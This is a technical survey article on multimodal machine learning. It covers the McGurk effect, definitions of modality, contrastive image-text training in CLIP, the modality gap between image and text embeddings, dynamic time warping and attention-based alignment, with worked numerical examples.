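# Multimodal Machine Learning: How Models Combine Text, Images and Audio, and Where They Fail

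## What a modality is and what counts as multimodal learning

Multimodal machine learning builds models that process and relate more than one kind of information, chiefly text, images and sound. Examples include an assistant that answers a spoken question about a photograph and a program that writes captions for video. Some of the earliest work in the field was on speech, motivated partly by the McGurk effect, an illusion in which seeing a speaker's lips move can change the sound a listener hears.

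McGurk and MacDonald (1976), in *Hearing lips and seeing voices*, showed adults a film of a young woman talking. Her lips formed "ga-ga" while the soundtrack played "ba-ba", and the adults reported hearing "da-da", which was in neither. When the pairing was reversed, most of them reported a mixture such as "bagba". The same people identified the syllables correctly when they listened without the picture. MacDonald (2017), in *Hearing Lips and Seeing Voices*, recalls that the discovery was accidental. He and McGurk wanted mismatched clips for a study of infants, and they assumed a technician had made a dubbing mistake until McGurk listened with his eyes closed and then open.

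Psychologists now call this the McGurk effect, and it varies more than the first report suggested. MacDonald puts the rate for adults in that study at 98%. Magnotti, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English*, tested 307 people on nine clips, and participants reported the fused syllable on 48% of trials in China and 44% in the United States. Some people never experienced the illusion and others always did, and the rate ranged from 14% for the weakest clip to 83% for the strongest. The 1976 tapes are lost, so nobody can check whether they produced the illusion unusually often.

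Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency (2017), in the survey *Multimodal Machine Learning*, credit the effect with motivating audio-visual speech recognition, in which a program transcribes speech from the sound together with video of the speaker's mouth. The chapter *Audiovisual automatic speech recognition* adds an older reason, Sumby and Pollack's 1954 measurements of how much seeing a speaker helps listeners in noise. Lips show where in the mouth a consonant forms, which helps separate sounds that the ear confuses, such as "m" and "n". Petajan reported the first automatic system in 1984. His program reduced video of a face to black-and-white images of the mouth, measured the mouth's height, width, perimeter and area, and used the measurements to rescore the two most likely words from an ordinary recogniser. It handled one speaker and 100 words. In later systems, according to Baltrušaitis and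 colleagues, video helped mainly when the sound was noisy, because otherwise both signals carried the same information. But the chapter also reports gains in clean sound for a large-vocabulary system built at a Johns Hopkins University workshop in 2000.

### Definitions and hard cases

Baltrušaitis and colleagues define a modality as "the way in which something happens or is experienced" and call a research problem multimodal when it includes several modalities. They focus on written or spoken language, visual signals, and vocal signals, meaning sounds and features of the voice such as intonation. A spoken sentence therefore involves two modalities, because its words are language and its tone is a vocal signal.

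Liang, Zadeh and Morency (2022), in *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning*, keep nearly the same definition of a modality (a way in which a natural phenomenon "is perceived or expressed") but define multimodal research more narrowly, as the study of modalities that are heterogeneous, connected and interacting. Heterogeneous modalities differ in their basic elements (characters against video frames), their structure, how much information and noise they carry, and how much they matter to the task. Connected modalities share information, as a photograph and its caption do. Connections exist in the data, but an interaction arises only when someone or something combines the modalities to reach an answer. "Da-da" is an interaction because neither the sound nor the lips would produce it alone.

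Liang and colleagues also place modalities on a spectrum from raw to abstract. A microphone recording is raw, the words extracted from it are more abstract, and a judgement of the speaker's mood is more abstract still. They treat heterogeneity as a matter of degree too, which helps with cases that are hard to classify under a yes-or-no definition.

Pictures of the same street from two cameras are one modality under the 2017 definition, because a person sees both. Liang and colleagues similarly put two images of one view from the same camera near the homogeneous end of their scale. Infrared pictures are harder to classify. Humans cannot see infrared light, so a definition based on human experience has no obvious place for it. Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank (2021) make this one of their criticisms of the 2017 wording in *What is Multimodality?* They propose that a machine learning task is multimodal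 when its inputs or outputs have different representations, or consist of different "atomic units of information". Units differ in type when no one-to-one mapping links them. Infrared and visible-light pictures are both grids of photon counts, and shifting the frequency by a fixed amount turns one into the other, so Parcalabescu and colleagues count them as a single modality. However, the mapping only converts the units. No formula recovers the warmth of a wall from its colour, and measuring that warmth is the reason for installing the infrared camera. Liang (2026), in *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, lists thermal imaging and depth cameras as further visual modalities.

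Liang and colleagues consider two languages that express the same meaning slightly heterogeneous. Parcalabescu and colleagues treat English and Japanese as one modality if both reach the model as Unicode, the standard character code, and as two if they do not. The answer then depends on the file format, which is reasonable because a program needs quite different machinery to get a sentence out of a photograph of a page than out of a text file, even though a human reader simply looks at both. In a contest to detect hateful memes, the winning systems were multimodal because they took in each picture and, separately, the words printed on it as a string of characters. A system that read the words straight from the pixels would solve the same task, on the same data, with one modality.

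Speech and its transcript show why the definition of a modality has to include the task. If the task needs only the words, a transcript can replace the recording, and a model that receives the transcript is working with text, even though the source was audio. If the task depends on hesitation or intonation, the transcript has lost information that later processing cannot restore, so speech and text are two modalities. Each case depends on the form in which the information reaches the model. Text, images and sound clearly differ in form, and the literature treats them as different modalities.

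### How a model takes in text, images and sound

A neural network computes with numbers, and the part that converts one modality's input into numbers is called an encoder. AV-HuBERT, an audio-visual speech network from 2022, has two encoders, which Portillo López (2026) describes in *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*. One takes the sound wave, sampled 16,000 times a second, and the other takes a 96-by-96-pixel image of the area around the speaker's mouth, 25 times a second. A 24-layer network then combines the two streams.

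The models behind today's assistants process sequences of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. An image usually becomes a grid of small square patches with one token for each, and a recording becomes a row of short slices. For every token the model computes an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents the token in later calculations. In the large version of AV-HuBERT, each embedding has 1,024 numbers. Training arranges embeddings so that similar inputs lie close together. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

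Training needs a score for how wrong the model currently is, the loss. Suppose a network must choose among "ba", "da" and "ga". It computes a raw score $z$ for each candidate and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y|x)=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer, here 0.41 if the answer is "ba" and 2.41 if it is "ga". Training changes the network's internal numbers, called parameters, in many small steps that lower the average loss over the examples. Other losses are computed directly on embeddings and are lower when the embeddings of matching items are closer together.

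A language model is a network trained to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. It writes an answer by predicting one token, appending it and predicting again. A multimodal language model also accepts tokens that an encoder has made from an image or audio recording, and bases its predictions on the whole sequence.

Networks of this kind show the McGurk effect without being trained to. In *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect*, Grasse and Tata (2024) gave mismatched words to several networks trained only on speech in which sound and lips matched. For example, they paired the sound "mail" with lips forming "deal", which tends to make people hear "nail". They then checked which of the three words had embeddings nearest to those of the mismatched input. The nearest was often the fused word, such as "nail", especially after training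 on noisy sound. As the noise in training increased, the influence of the lips grew up to a point, which fits the older finding that lips help most when hearing is hard. At the highest noise levels, the network failed to learn to combine the two signals at all.

Portillo López compared AV-HuBERT with people. The network gave the fused syllable on 17 of 25 mismatched clips (68%), compared with 21 of 44 people (48%), and gave the right syllable on 24 of 25 matching clips. He interprets the gap between the network and people as a rigid bias towards fusion. With so few trials, a gap of that size could be chance. Each person also saw only one clip, which matters because the illusion's strength varies so much from clip to clip. The evidence that the network is susceptible to the illusion is much stronger than the evidence that it differs from people.

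### The five problems of the 2017 survey

The survey grew out of teaching. *Multimodal Machine Learning*, a tutorial given the same year (Morency and Baltrušaitis, 2017), presents the same five challenges and traces the material to a Carnegie Mellon course of spring 2016 and two earlier tutorials. Older surveys had sorted methods mostly by whether they join the modalities early (as features) or late (as decisions). Baltrušaitis and colleagues thought this too narrow and divided the field by the problem to solve.

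Representation is the problem of expressing data from several modalities as vectors that exploit both what the modalities share and what each adds. A model can compute one joint vector from all the modalities, or a separate vector for each and coordinate them. The difficulties include combining unlike sources and handling different levels of noise and missing modalities. A neural network trained on both sound and picture has no natural way to cope when one is missing.

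Translation means converting an item in one modality into its counterpart in another, such as an image into a caption or a text into speech. Evaluating the results is an open problem because many different captions of one photograph can be correct. Human judges are slow and expensive, and automatic scores, which measure a caption's similarity to reference captions, agree poorly with the judges. In one well-known captioning contest, many programs outscored humans on every automatic measure, but human judges ranked the entries differently. Researchers proposed visual question answering, in which a system answers a question about an image, partly to make evaluation easier, since a question can have a correct answer. Baltrušaitis and colleagues warned that some questions were ambiguous and that the questions introduced bias.

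In multimodal learning, alignment means finding correspondences between parts of different modalities, such as the region of a photograph that a phrase describes or the moment in a cooking video that shows a given step of the recipe. This is unrelated to aligning an AI system with human aims. In 2017 few datasets had these correspondences marked. There is also no obvious way to measure how similar a phrase is to a patch of pixels, and a part of one signal may have several counterparts in the other or none.

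Fusion, the joining of modalities to predict an outcome, is difficult partly because the signals may differ in timing. One may be dense and continuous while the other consists of rare events, and the two may be out of step. Noise differs between modalities and changes from moment to moment, so a model that always relies on the microphone will be wrong when a lorry passes. It is also hard to build models that benefit from a second signal when it only repeats the first. Baltrušaitis and colleagues add that, with neural networks in particular, it is difficult to tell which modality a prediction relied on.

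The remaining challenge, co-learning, uses a modality with plentiful data to help another with little, usually during training only. In one of their examples a speech recogniser that works from sound passes on what it has learned to a lip-reading network, which afterwards needs no sound. Under this heading they also put conceptual grounding, learning the meanings of words from images or sounds as well as from text. It does not always help, and makes sense only where the images or sounds bear on the task. (In work on assistants, "grounding" now more often means the dependence of an answer on what the image or sound actually contains.)

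### The regrouping of 2022

Five years later, Morency and two different colleagues made a new list. Liang and colleagues explain that the field had grown so broad that its common themes had become hard to identify. From their three principles and a review of recent work, they derive six entries: representation, alignment, reasoning, generation, transference and quantification.

Fusion stopped being a separate category and became part of representation. The 2017 survey had already noted that deep networks blur the line between the two, because the same layers learn to represent the inputs and to predict from them. Translation became part of generation, along with summarising multimodal material and producing content in several modalities at once. Co-learning became part of transference, the transfer of knowledge between modalities.

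Reasoning and quantification are new as headings. Reasoning covers answers that take several steps of inference from evidence in different modalities. Quantification is the study of how much each modality matters, what biases and noise it brings, which interactions a trained model has captured, and why joint training is difficult. The 2017 complaint that nobody could tell which modality a prediction relied on now falls under quantification.

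Liang now lists the challenges as integration, alignment, reasoning, generation, generalization and experience (how people and AI systems interact). Liang also extends the field to touch, smell and taste. Quantification is no longer listed as a challenge and is now part of a separate scientific theme. Integration, the new name for learning joint representations, involves a tension that the earlier surveys did not stress. The more the modalities differ, the more specialised their encoders must be, and the further apart the resulting embeddings tend to lie.

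## Representation: placing text, images and audio in a common space

The choice between one joint vector and separate, coordinated ones matters most when an input is missing.

### Joint and coordinated representations

Baltrušaitis and colleagues write a joint representation as

$$x_m=f(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ represent the single modalities and $f$ is some function of all of them, usually a neural network. The simplest $f$ just lays the vectors end to end. A coordinated representation has one function per modality:

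$$f(x_1)\sim g(x_2)$$

Here $f$ could be an image encoder and $g$ a text encoder. The sign $\sim$ stands for whatever constraint training places on their outputs, such as a high cosine similarity between a photograph and its caption.

A joint representation is computed from all the modalities together, so Baltrušaitis and colleagues recommend it for tasks where every modality is available when the model is used, such as audio-visual speech recognition. By 2017, deep Boltzmann machines, networks that learn a probability distribution over all the modalities, could already fill in a missing modality from the others, but they took a lot of computation to train. The language models behind today's assistants handle missing modalities more easily because they read a sequence of tokens, which can leave out the image. Their representation is still joint, since a mechanism called attention makes each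 token's embedding depend on the other tokens.

Coordinated representations suit tasks in which only one modality is present at use, such as search. A photo library can embed all its pictures in advance with the image encoder. When someone types a query, the text encoder embeds it and the program returns the pictures with the nearest vectors. The drawback is that neither encoder receives the other's input, and the model combines their outputs only in a similarity score, so it cannot capture an interaction like the McGurk effect.

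### From canonical correlation analysis to CLIP

Canonical correlation analysis finds linear projections, one for each modality, that make the projected vectors of matching items correlate as strongly as possible. Kernel versions allowed nonlinear projections but scaled poorly to large datasets, and deep canonical correlation analysis replaced the projections with neural networks. Because all of these methods maximise only correlation, they mostly lose information that the modalities don't share.

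Other researchers trained models with ranking losses. WSABIE learned linear maps for images and their annotations so that the right annotation for an image scored higher than a wrong one. DeViSE (2013) used a similar loss with richer image and word embeddings, so that the word "dog" ended up closer to a picture of a dog than to a picture of a car. Later models embedded whole sentences instead of single words.

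OpenAI's CLIP (2021) has the same basic design, with one encoder for images and one for text, connected only by the loss. OpenAI trained it on a web-scale collection of images with accompanying text. CLIP can classify images without further training (zero-shot classification) by comparing each image's vector with the vectors of the category names. Some search engines and image generators also use its embedding space.

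### Contrastive training

CLIP's training method raises the similarity of matching pairs above that of mismatched ones. Each step starts with a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions. The encoders turn them into vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and $y_1,\dots,y_N$, scaled to length 1, so that the dot product $x_i\cdot y_j$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. That gives a table of $N^2$ similarities, of which $N$ belong to true pairs and the other $N^2-N$ to mismatches. For each image, the program treats the similarities to all the captions as raw scores and converts them into probabilities, just as a classifier would for "ba", "da" and "ga". The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right caption:

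$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}$$

A second loss trains the model to pick the right image for each caption, and CLIP minimises the average of the two losses. Dividing the scores by a small temperature $\tau$ magnifies the differences between them.

Suppose an image has similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the only other caption in the batch. At temperature 1, the right caption gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.1})$, about 0.52, which is barely above chance. At temperature 0.01, the difference of 0.10 is scaled up to 10, and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-10})$, about 0.99995. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so at temperature 1 even the largest possible gap between the two captions would give only 0.88. CLIP learns its temperature along with its other parameters, starting at 0.07 and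 ending at 0.01.

A lower temperature also increases the loss when the wrong caption scores higher. With two captions, if the wrong one's similarity to the image is 0.10 higher than the right one's, the loss for that image is 0.74 at temperature 1 and 10 at temperature 0.01.

The loss also ignores the overall level of the similarities. Adding a constant $c$ to all of them changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{(s_{ii}+c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_{ij}+c)/\tau}}=\frac{e^{c/\tau}\,e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{e^{c/\tau}\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}=\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

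The contrastive loss depends only on the differences between similarity scores, so a match at 0.30 against a mismatch at 0.20 gives the same loss as 0.90 against 0.80. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, use this property to rewrite the loss with the average similarity subtracted from every score. The right caption has to rank first by a sufficient margin, but it need not be close to its image, since a cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees.

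### The modality gap

Image and text embeddings do in fact stay apart. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 photographs and captions with CLIP and found the images in one region of the space and the captions in another. (Weixin Liang, the first author, is not the Liang of the 2022 regrouping.) They called the separation the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the mean image vector and the mean text vector:

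$$\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\right\|$$

For CLIP this was 0.82, where 0 would mean that the centres coincide and 2 is the largest value possible. Some later papers use the angle between the two means instead. Liang, Zhang and colleagues found gaps in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences too, and a widely used audio–text model, CLAP, has gaps of 0.36 to 0.64 depending on the dataset. (*TokenSwap* (2026) uses "modality gap" for something else, the accuracy a language model loses when pictures replace some of the words in a question.)

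A gap between image and caption embeddings can coexist with a low loss. Suppose every image has the coordinate $+0.41$ along one direction and every caption has $-0.41$, so the means lie 0.82 apart, and the remaining coordinates encode the content. If the content parts of an image and a caption have cosine $s$, the full vectors have similarity $0.83s-0.17$. The constant does not affect the loss. The factor 0.83 shrinks every margin, which has the same effect as raising the temperature from 0.010 to 0.012. A perfectly matched pair has a similarity of only 0.66, but it still ranks first.

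### Why the gap forms

Part of the gap exists before training begins. Liang, Zhang and colleagues passed data through encoders with random weights and found that each encoder's outputs fell within a narrow cone. Pairs of embeddings from a random image network had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Nonlinear steps between the layers were responsible, since random networks without them showed little of the effect. The same network, initialised 25 times and given identical inputs, produced a cone in a different place each time, so two encoders start with their embeddings in different places.

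To test how much of the final gap comes from initialization, they trained CLIP models from scratch on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. With the usual initialization, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. In another run, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, reducing the initial gap to 0.04, but it grew to 0.75 during training. Starting with the embeddings aligned therefore reduced the final gap by less than half, and the loss produced the rest.

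To remove every difference between the two sides, Mager and colleagues gave two encoders the same architecture and starting weights, and trained them on pairs of distorted copies of the same handwritten digit. At temperature 0.01 the two sets of embeddings still moved 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier could always identify which encoder had produced a vector. At 0.09 the distance was 0.07. This is strong evidence that a gap can form without different starting weights or different kinds of data. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, had already found a gap in an idealised simulation without the other suspected causes, and proposed calling it a "contrastive gap".

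Temperature also affects the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Liang, Zhang and colleagues shifted the trained embeddings towards each other and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's own temperature of 0.01, the existing gap gave the lowest loss, but at higher temperatures, closing it reduced the loss. When they continued training CLIP at six different temperatures, the gap shrank or closed at 0.1 and 1 but not at lower values.

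Mismatched pairs help explain why low temperatures have this effect. Liang, Zhang and colleagues call a pair mismatched when the image lies closer to another image's caption than to its own, which happens with near-identical photographs and careless annotation. In their simulation of six pairs on a sphere, two of them mismatched, the loss worked against closing the gap. Without the mismatches, it did not. Mager and colleagues explain why. Suppose one image ranks the wrong caption ahead by 0.10, and another ranks the right one ahead by 0.10. At temperature 0.01 their losses add up to about 10, nearly all of it from the mistake. If all the similarities move halfway towards their average, no ranking changes, but the total falls to about 5. At temperature 1 the same change would lower the total by only 0.002. A model that cannot avoid some mistakes can thus lower its loss by making all its similarities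 more alike. If every caption is about equally similar to a given image, the captions form a tight cluster at some distance from it.

Another explanation is that images and captions contain unequal amounts of information. "A small bird on a branch" fits thousands of photographs, so no encoder could give them all the same vector as the caption and still tell them apart. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found two COCO captions with a similarity of 0.97 whose photographs had a similarity of −0.06, and two photographs with a similarity of 0.96 whose captions had a similarity of only 0.44. Overall, similarities between photographs and similarities between the corresponding captions disagreed about three times as much as two text models disagreed with each other. CLIP's own two encoders disagreed 2.9 times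 as much, hardly better than encoders trained separately. They attribute this mismatch to the data and expect it to persist however large the models become.

But this measure compares the internal arrangement of each modality, not the distance between their centres, and two clouds of points could have different shapes but the same centre. The digit experiment also produced a gap without any imbalance in information. Unequal information most likely contributes indirectly, by causing unavoidable ranking mistakes, which are the reason a gap lowers the training loss at low temperature.

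Theorists disagree about whether the loss causes the modality gap. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that the gap is zero at the minimum of the loss, even if each modality occupies a cone. They attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which the embeddings of each modality fill only some of the dimensions. If images and captions collapse onto two different hyperplanes, the gap shrinks only to the smallest angle between them. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, agree that the lowest possible loss has no gap but argue that training may not reach it. Once each true pair is closer than any mismatched pair, the loss and its gradient are almost zero, so learning nearly stops. In their simulations, a gap remained even when the embeddings were initially spread equally across all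 dimensions.

Chowers and colleagues also describe how this happens. The two clouds start out tight and far apart. The loss pushes back the points nearest the other modality and pulls in the points furthest from it, so each cloud flattens along the direction of the gap. When all the images share one coordinate in that direction and all the captions share another, the pushes and pulls along it cancel, and training aligns only the remaining directions. The explanation assumes tight, separate clusters at the start, as in randomly initialised CLIP models. It does not cover the digit experiment, where the two encoders began as copies of each other and the low temperature first has to create the gap.

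### Whether closing it helps

Early results on the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings were mixed. Liang, Zhang and colleagues found that a larger gap raised CLIP's accuracy on one set of everyday pictures from 90.1% to 90.8%, while a smaller one raised its accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5%. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 also reduced how often CLIP gave photographs of faces animal or criminal labels, for example from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces and from 6.3% to 5.2% for Middle Eastern faces.

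Raising the temperature closes the gap but makes the model much worse at retrieval and classification. When Mager and colleagues continued CLIP's training on COCO at a high temperature, the gap fell from 0.88 to 0.02. But the model ranked the right caption first for only 49.7% of images, down from 75.8%, and its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, fell from 51.9% to 15.5%. Their own remedy swaps images and captions for a small fraction of each batch, so that some of the mismatched pairs consist of two images. If the modalities drift apart, an image becomes more similar to other images than to its own caption, and the loss rises. With 1% swapped, the gap fell to 0.12, retrieval stayed the same and ImageNet accuracy rose to 54.0%. With half the batch swapped, the gap fell further, to 0.05, but ImageNet accuracy dropped to 46.3%.

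Another option is to change the shape of the space. In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) made the numbers in each embedding non-negative with a sum of one, like a set of probabilities. This cut the distance between the modalities' means by 97–99% on five audio–text and image–text datasets. Some of the reduction comes from the change of scale, because all distances tend to be smaller in such a space. When divided by the spread within each modality, the distance for a simple linear adapter on COCO fell by about a third, from 0.73 to 0.48. Finding images from text became slightly worse there (0.711 to 0.691 on a ranking score from 0 to 1), and finding audio from text became slightly better on one sound dataset.

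Other remedies don't change the trained model. CLIP can label a picture as a dog when it compares "a photo of a dog" with "a photo of a frog", but as a frog when the wording changes to "photograph of the". Chowers and colleagues prove that a large gap between images and captions makes such flips more likely, because a small shift in the captions then moves the boundary between the labels further. When they moved the captions towards the images, noise and lower-precision storage of the vectors changed the models' answers less often. Accuracy on undisturbed inputs stayed the same.

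Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, split the embeddings of six models into many simpler features. Most features were active for both images and text, but a few strong ones were active for only one. Removing those few closed the gap between image and text embeddings, which shifting the means did not do. Retrieval performance barely fell in five of the models and fell more in the smaller CLIP. These results come from reconstructions that captured 74–89% of the variation in the original embeddings, so they may not fully carry over to the originals.

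For systems that use an image and a text together, a moderate gap between the image and text vectors seems to work best. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, concatenated the two vectors and trained a linear classifier on medical and everyday datasets. Narrowing the gap improved the results, but closing it completely sometimes made them slightly worse, particularly on photographs of retinas. A linear classifier can normally compensate for a constant shift, so the improvement probably comes from rescaling the vectors to length 1 after the shift, or from easier training.

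*One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) explains much of this disagreement. In the versions of CLIP and SigLIP (a similar model from Google) that Sharma and Saxena tested, a single direction accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the means. They then compared, on three tasks, four operations loosely called "removing the gap". In standard retrieval, a text query searches only images, or an image query searches only texts. In mixed search, images and texts are ranked together in one index. The table gives the change from the unmodified embeddings.

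| Operation | Classification (percentage points) | Standard retrieval (mean recall, 0 to 1) | Mixed search (ranking score, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average position along the main direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the main direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it and rescale to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's whole mean vector and rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

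In classification, one image is compared with a fixed list of class names. Subtracting a constant vector from the image adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each class, because the names differ in how far they extend along that vector's direction. This changed 27% of predictions, slightly more of them for the worse than for the better. Chowers and colleagues avoided the problem by first removing from the shift any part along which the captions vary, so that every caption moved by the same amount relative to an image and the ranking did not change. In standard retrieval, the harm comes from the rescaling, which stretches each candidate by a different factor.

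Correcting for the gap helps mixed search the most. With the original embeddings, a text query ranks practically all texts above all images, however relevant an image is. When Sharma and Saxena counted only items of the other modality as relevant, the ranking score was 0.0002. Deleting the main direction raised it to 0.2160 and subtracting the whole means raised it to 0.2417, while deleting random directions had no effect. On a benchmark whose documents contain text, images or both, the same two corrections raised the score from 0.4543 to 0.6612 and 0.6892, respectively. So a search engine with one index for everything should correct for the gap, but one that only uses text to find images has little reason to. The study covers models that have separate encoders and compare embeddings by similarity. When Sharma and Saxena predicted the effects on a model they had not used before, they got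 the direction of the effects right in all seven cases but the size in only one.

### Spaces for more than two modalities

In 2017, coordinated spaces mostly covered two modalities. One obstacle to adding more is that four modalities form six kinds of pair, and matched examples are plentiful for some, such as photographs and captions, but not for others. A common solution is to match each of the other modalities to text. In *Fusion Embedding*, Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) froze a finished model that embeds text, images and video, and trained a small connector that places audio near the matching text. The system could then find images from sounds, although it was never trained on matched sounds and images.

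The contrastive loss does not guarantee this transfer. If a recording of barking and a photograph of a dog each lie 73 degrees from the caption "a dog barking", the angle between them could be anything from 0 to about 145 degrees. Transfer works because the recordings and images near a caption tend to share its content. This is only a tendency, so the evidence for transfer has to come from experiments like this one.

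*Ovis-Embedding* (2026) starts from a language model that already processes text, images, audio and video together and trains it to produce embeddings, rather than adding an audio path to a model built for text and images. Such a model can also embed combinations of these inputs. *OmniRetriever* (2026) covers twelve search directions among audio, video and text, six of which involve a pair, such as finding a video with its soundtrack from a sentence. An audio–text specialist and a video–text specialist together cover only four of the twelve. The vector for a video with its soundtrack is a joint representation of the two in a space coordinated with text, so one model now combines the 2017 categories. OmniRetriever still trails the best video–text specialists at video–text search.

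Such models are no longer rare. *Syn-Omni* (2026) compares twelve of them on video tasks and reports average scores from 35.0 to 45.5. Their coverage of data types is still uneven. *Efficient and High-Fidelity Omni Modality Retrieval* (2026) presents a model that embeds images, video, audio and text, but leaves speech, depth maps and 3D data to future work.

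## Cross-modal alignment: matching the parts of one signal to the parts of another

A photograph and its caption can have similar embeddings even if nothing in the model links the word "bird" to the part of the picture that shows one. Baltrušaitis and colleagues call finding such links alignment. The word also has a meaning in AI safety, and in work on embeddings it means the closeness of whole vectors, so Liang's "misaligned representations" are embeddings that lie far apart. A single paper can use the word in more than one sense. In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) ask whether the sound and picture of a video are aligned in time, and then describe an "alignment recipe" that trains a model to prefer better answers.

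Baltrušaitis and colleagues divide alignment methods into explicit and implicit ones. In explicit alignment, the goal is to find the matches, as when a program matches the scenes of a film to the chapters of the book it was adapted from. In implicit alignment, matching is a step in another task. For example, a captioning model may learn to match words to image regions because this helps it write captions, even without examples of correct matches.

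### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping explicitly aligns two sequences that progress at different speeds, such as a slow and a fast reading of the same sentence. Suppose measurements of one reading give 1, 1, 3, 4 and measurements of the other give 1, 3, 5. Let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between element $i$ of the first sequence and element $j$ of the second, here the absolute difference. Let $D(i,j)$ be the lowest total distance for matching the first $i$ elements of one with the first $j$ of the other. Then

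$$D(i,j)=d(i,j)+\min\big(D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\big)$$

The three terms in the minimum correspond to the three ways to reach the current pair: advancing only the first sequence, advancing only the second, or advancing both. The calculation starts from $D(1,1)=d(1,1)$ and sets cells outside the table to infinity.

| First sequence ↓ / second → | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
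| 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In the cell where 3 meets 3, for example, the distance is 0 and the lowest neighbour is also 0, so the total is 0. The bottom right cell gives the total distance of the best matching, 1. Tracing the choices backwards shows that both 1s of the first sequence match the single 1 of the second, 3 matches 3, and 4 matches 5. These sequences have 25 possible matchings, but the table has only 12 cells to fill, and this gap grows very quickly as the sequences get longer.

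The method assumes that both sequences present their content in the same order. Reversing the second sequence to 5, 3, 1 raises the alignment cost from 1 to 9, although the numbers are the same. A cooking video that opens with the finished dish violates this assumption too. The method also has to match every element to something, so it attaches a cook's remark about the weather to some step of the recipe.

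Time warping also assumes that the distance between a part of one signal and a part of the other can be measured. Subtraction works for two lists of similar measurements, but not for a sentence and a film frame. Some researchers therefore defined a distance by hand. To align television episodes with plot summaries, one group treated a scene and a sentence as similar if the same characters appeared in both. Others combined time warping with canonical correlation analysis to learn the distance and the alignment together, and a later version used deep canonical correlation analysis.

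### Attention as implicit alignment

Most current models align implicitly, through attention. From each token's embedding, the network computes three vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, by multiplying the embedding by learned matrices. To update the embedding of a word, it compares the word's query with the key of every image region $j$ and converts the results into weights that sum to 1:

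$$a_j=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{\,q\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the queries and keys. Dot products tend to grow with $d$, and without the division nearly all the weight could go to one region. The divisor has the same function as the temperature in contrastive training.

Suppose the word "dog" has the query (2, 0, 2, 0), and a picture has three regions: a dog with the key (2, 0, 1, 0), grass with (0, 1, 1, 0) and sky with (0, 2, 0, 1). The dot products are 6, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 3, 1 and 0, and the weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The word's new embedding therefore draws mostly on the dog region. Earlier captioning networks compressed the whole image into one vector before generating the first word, and they tended to lose information in long outputs. With attention, the network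 can draw on different regions for each word.

Attention weights can mislead as explanations of a model's answer, although Baltrušaitis and colleagues count easier interpretation among the benefits of attention, since a map of the weights over a photograph often looks like such an explanation. A region's contribution is its weight times its value vector, so a region with a smaller weight can contribute more. If the dog's value vector has length 1 and the grass's has length 10, the grass contributes 1.14 and the dog 0.84, although the dog's weight is seven times as large. Models also repeat the calculation over many layers, with several sets of weights in each. After the first layer, the embedding at the dog's position already contains information from other regions and from the question, so a large weight on that position doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on the dog's pixels.

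Changing a model's internal states and checking whether its answer changes is a better test of alignment than inspecting its attention weights. Activation patching does this by copying internal states from one run into another. In *SyncRA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-Omni, an open model for text, images, sound and video. They found that the model's answers to questions about a spoken phrase depended on the states from the moment it was spoken. Attention weights are useful for suggesting which states to test.

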